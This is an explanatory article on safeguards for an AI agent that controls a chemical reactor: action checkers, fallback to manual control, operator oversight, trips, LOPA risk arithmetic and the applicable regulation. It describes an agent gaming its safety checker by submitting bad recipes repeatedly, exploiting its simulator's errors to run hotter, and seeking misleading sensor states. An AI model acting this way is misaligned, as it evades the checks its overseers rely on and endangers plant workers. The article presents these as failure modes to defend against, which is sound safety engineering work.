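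### A checker with its own information

An *action checker*, also called a safety filter or shield, predicts the result of each action before the action reaches the controllers. If the prediction is unacceptable, the checker keeps the previous setting or substitutes a new one. A common method is to find the substitute a′ that minimizes

‖a′ − a‖² subject to T̂(s, a′) ≤ 180 °C,

where a is the agent's action, s is the current state and T̂ is the predicted peak temperature. In words, the checker picks the action closest to the agent's choice among those that it predicts will stay within the limit.

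The protection depends entirely on T̂. With no back-off, the best-looking of the reactor's 100 recipes has a predicted peak of 180 °C and a true peak that averages 190 °C. A checker that uses the same twin also predicts 180 °C and approves the recipe. A checker that uses an equally accurate model with independent errors would reject it about 99% of the time. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the rejection rate falls to about 80%.

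An agent can also get a bad recipe past a good checker by trying repeatedly. A recipe with a true peak of 187 °C has about a 4% chance of passing the independent checker. If the agent submits 20 such recipes and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. The checker should count rejections and hand the plant to conventional control after a few.

Some checks need hardly any model. For example, a checker could require the reactor to keep at least 200 kW of spare cooling. It would calculate the heat the jacket removes from the cooling water's flow rate and temperature rise. If 17 kg of water a second warms by 10 °C, the jacket is removing about 710 kW. That leaves 290 kW to spare with both pumps running but only 40 kW with one, so the checker would block the agent from stopping the second pump.

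This rule uses neither the twin nor the thermometer in the vessel, but it does depend on the jacket's recorded cooling capacity. If fouling has reduced the two-pump capacity from 1,000 to 800 kW and nobody has updated the figure, the checker will report 290 kW of spare cooling when there is only 90 kW.

### Returning to conventional control

The agent's control should end automatically under conditions such as stale data, repeated rejections or cooling water warmer than in any trial. In guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies advise owners to set such thresholds in advance and make sure the plant can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

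The fallback has to begin while the conventional controllers can still recover, and it may need to do more than hold the last settings. In the one-pump example, the heat release of 781 kW exceeds the jacket's capacity by 31 kW. The cooling valve is already fully open, so an ordinary temperature controller cannot increase the cooling. If heat release is proportional to feed, cutting the feed by 4% would only stop the temperature from rising. Restoring a 200 kW reserve would require a cut of about 30% or the second pump.

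Switching to conventional control removes the policy and the twin, but the conventional controllers usually use the same sensors. If cold feed made a thermometer read low, they too would respond to the wrong temperature.

### What can operators catch?

Operators need time to notice a problem, work out the cause and act. With the 31 kW surplus, the vessel warms by about 11 °C an hour at first, so an alarm at 180 °C gives them up to 50 minutes before the trip. That is enough to check another instrument and start the second pump. But if both pumps fail at full production, 710 kW of heat warms the vessel by more than 4 °C a minute, and the alarm comes barely two minutes before the trip. The owner shouldn't count on operators in that case. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that acts directly on a process, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

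A successful agent also leaves operators with less practice at manual control. If five crews share the shifts, one takeover a week gives each crew about ten a year, while two takeovers a year give each crew about one every two and a half years, usually when something has already gone wrong. Regular manual operation would preserve the skill. Practice on a training simulator is safer, but a simulator copied from the agent's twin may teach operators the twin's errors.

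The agencies also recommend training staff to check AI output against evidence such as other sensors and their own senses. Operators often see the same readings as the agent, so a wrong reading can mislead both. At Texas City, the crew relied on a gauge that showed a falling level while the tower filled.

Requiring operators to approve every action may not provide much protection. An agent that acts every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 recommendations a year. Suppose one in 10,000 is dangerous, and the operators reject 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the good ones. They would reject about 353 recommendations a year, of which about three would be dangerous. Each mistaken rejection reduces production somewhat and gives the operators another reason to trust the agent next time.

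At the synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, the valve movements that worried operators turned out well. Operators with that experience might hesitate to intervene when the agent is wrong, so they should be able to stop it without asking permission. It would also help to ask them to review only unusual actions and to show them a measurement the agent doesn't use.

A person is not always the safer choice, as Texas City and Three Mile Island showed. Operators are most useful when they have time to think and when they know something that isn't in the software, such as that the second pump often fails to start.

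### The trip and the relief valve

The trip activates at 190 °C regardless of the recipe or whether an AI chose it. To keep it independent, engineers should make sure the agent can't change the trip's settings or bypass it.

Separate hardware isn't enough if the same conditions mislead both systems. If the trip's thermometer also sits beside the feed inlet, cold feed will cool both sensors, and the trip will act too late. The trip setting can also share an error with the twin. Suppose the chemists missed a decomposition reaction that starts at 185 °C. The twin would leave it out, and the engineers would have set the trip at 190 °C without knowing about the reaction. Stopping the feed also leaves unreacted material in the vessel.

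If the trip fails or comes too late, a relief valve or a bursting disc can still protect the vessel. Pressure opens it directly, without electricity or software, so the agent can't interfere with it.

But the agent can change the process so that the relief valve is too small. Engineers size the valve for the worst case they expect, such as a runaway reaction that releases 3,000 kW. If boiling away a kilogram of the liquid takes 350 kilojoules (kJ), the valve must pass about 8.6 kg of vapour a second. An agent might find a profitable recipe that lets more unreacted feed build up, so that a runaway releases 4,000 kW and produces 11.4 kg a second. The pressure could then keep rising with the valve fully open. The relief system at the Bayer plant in Institute also depended on an assumption that no longer held.

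Relief also protects the vessel and not necessarily the people nearby. What comes out has to go somewhere that can contain or burn it.

### How an agent uses up safety margin

*Layer of protection analysis*, or LOPA, is a rough calculation of whether the layers are enough. A team estimates how often an event that could lead to an accident occurs, and multiplies this frequency by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

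accident frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × …

Here f is the frequency of the starting event, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the layers' failure probabilities. Most teams estimate these values to the nearest power of ten.

Suppose the trip acts at 190 °C and operators used to run the reactor at a peak of 170 °C. Ten upsets a year briefly raised the temperature, one in ten of them by 10 °C or more and one in 100 by 20 °C or more. Only a rise of at least 20 °C triggered the trip, so it had to act about once every ten years. Engineers call each such occasion a *demand*. The agent runs the reactor at 180 °C, where a rise of 10 °C is enough, so there is now about one demand a year.

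| | Operators at 170 °C | Agent at 180 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on the trip | 0.1 a year | 1 a year |
| Chance that the trip fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Events the trip doesn't stop | 0.001 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Chance that relief fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Accidents | One in 10,000 years | One in 1,000 years |

The agent has stayed within the operating limit and hasn't disabled anything, but accidents are ten times as likely. An owner who wants no more than one accident in 10,000 years now has to run the reactor cooler or improve the trip. A trip that fails on one demand in 1,000, as in the earlier trial example, would be enough.

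Engineers grade trips by *safety integrity level*, or SIL. A SIL 1 trip fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and a SIL 2 trip between once in 100 and once in 1,000. Part 3 of IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, gives guidance on choosing the level (IEC, 2016). The standard also presents layer of protection analysis (LOPA), according to Wolters Kluwer's *Functional Safety* (2017).

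Plants have always needed protection from bad control, and a good trip can make some of the agent's mistakes harmless too. This is the best reason to spend money on the trip before spending it on a cleverer checker. But the trip will protect the plant from the agent as well as it does from other bad control only if the agent doesn't make the trip necessary more often, and the trip is as likely to work on the agent's mistakes as on any others.

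LOPA makes the same assumption when it multiplies probabilities. Suppose 5% of the agent's demands on the trip come from states in which cold feed makes both thermometers read low, so the trip always fails. The trip would then miss about 0.06 events a year instead of 0.01. The agent may also enter such states more often than chance, because a low reading lets it run the equipment hotter.

A team doing a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) should not credit a checker with reducing risk if it uses the same digital twin as the agent. Teams usually assume that even an independent function in the ordinary control system, or an operator responding to an alarm, fails at least one time in ten.

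The starting frequency is harder to estimate because an agent with a faulty objective can make the same mistake every time the conditions recur. Teams often assume that an ordinary control loop fails dangerously about once in ten years, but that figure is based on equipment that breaks at random.

The owner can at least check the assumption against experience. If the true rate were 0.1 demands a year, the chance of two or more in a year would be only 0.5%. Two trips in the agent's first year would therefore be strong evidence that the LOPA is wrong, even if the trip worked both times. Wolters Kluwer notes that plant owners must keep records of all incidents and process deviations, so the data should be available.

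None of these layers stops slow damage. A pipe connection that cracks after thousands of extra heating cycles trips nothing until it leaks, so the owner has to rely on inspection and on penalizing wear in the objective.

### What is binding, and what is advice?

Very little official material directly covers this arrangement, and much of it is voluntary. The US management-of-change rule is binding, but it governs how an owner approves a change and doesn't mention AI.

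In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and to add the AI's possible failures to existing safety procedures. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Yokkaichi and Aramco's Fadhili gas plant already give AI more active control than CISA and its partners advise, since the agents there act without approval of each move.

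IEC 61511 requires plants to keep the safety system separate enough from normal control that a control fault can't disable it. It is a standard, not a law, but regulators and contracts often refer to it. The set that IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1, with a 2017 amendment. A new edition of IEC 61508, the broader standard behind IEC 61511, is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A catalogue entry for IEC 61508-1 lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting.

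The closest match to the reactor is in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that covers conventional safety functions protecting equipment controlled by AI, as in the reactor. It also covers AI inside safety functions and AI that helps design them. It describes methods but doesn't set requirements. A more detailed series, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* includes the reactor's arrangement in the planned scope of Part 2. Part 3, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when the ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

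The main binding rules on AI come from the European Union, whose AI Act places duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. AI in regulated equipment is high-risk if it is a *safety component* and the equipment must undergo third-party assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act to clarify what counts as a safety component. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software used only for non-safety purposes such as performance optimization doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

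That exception could cover the reactor's agent. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently counts as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide, even though its purpose isn't safety. By the same reasoning, an agent that could overheat a pressure vessel would count. It is less clear whether software that a plant adds to its own control system is a component of the vessel, though under the draft an add-on or a remote service can qualify. The guidelines aren't law, and the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

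The Act also covers safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, gas, heating and water supply, but chemical production isn't on the list. Even for electricity, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples exclude software that optimizes a grid by forecasting demand, partly because other systems handle the core safety functions. That reasoning is sound for a forecast but would be a poor general rule, because the agent at the reactor makes accidents ten times as likely even though a separate trip handles the core safety function.

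Under the amended Act, the high-risk duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated equipment. For machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

High-risk systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union regulation doesn't settle whether new weights count as such a change, so an owner who installs an agent in 2027 and retrains it in 2029 may not know whether it is still exempt.

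The agencies' guidance, the EU regulation and the draft guidelines don't mention simulator exploitation, and neither do the published scopes of the ISO/IEC documents. CISA and its partners recommend validating AI in simulation before deployment, but don't warn that an agent may have learned to exploit the simulation.

The EU's emphasis on failure also doesn't clearly cover this problem. The European Commission counts incorrect outputs, drift and timing errors as failures, but an agent that runs the reactor at 187 °C because its twin predicts 179 °C is doing what its training rewarded. A vendor could argue that the agent hasn't failed, and a regulator could reply that its output was incorrect. The agent would probably be a safety component either way, because an ordinary fault such as a garbled set point could also overheat the vessel. The dispute would matter more for whether the vendor's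 risk assessment has to look for simulator exploitation.
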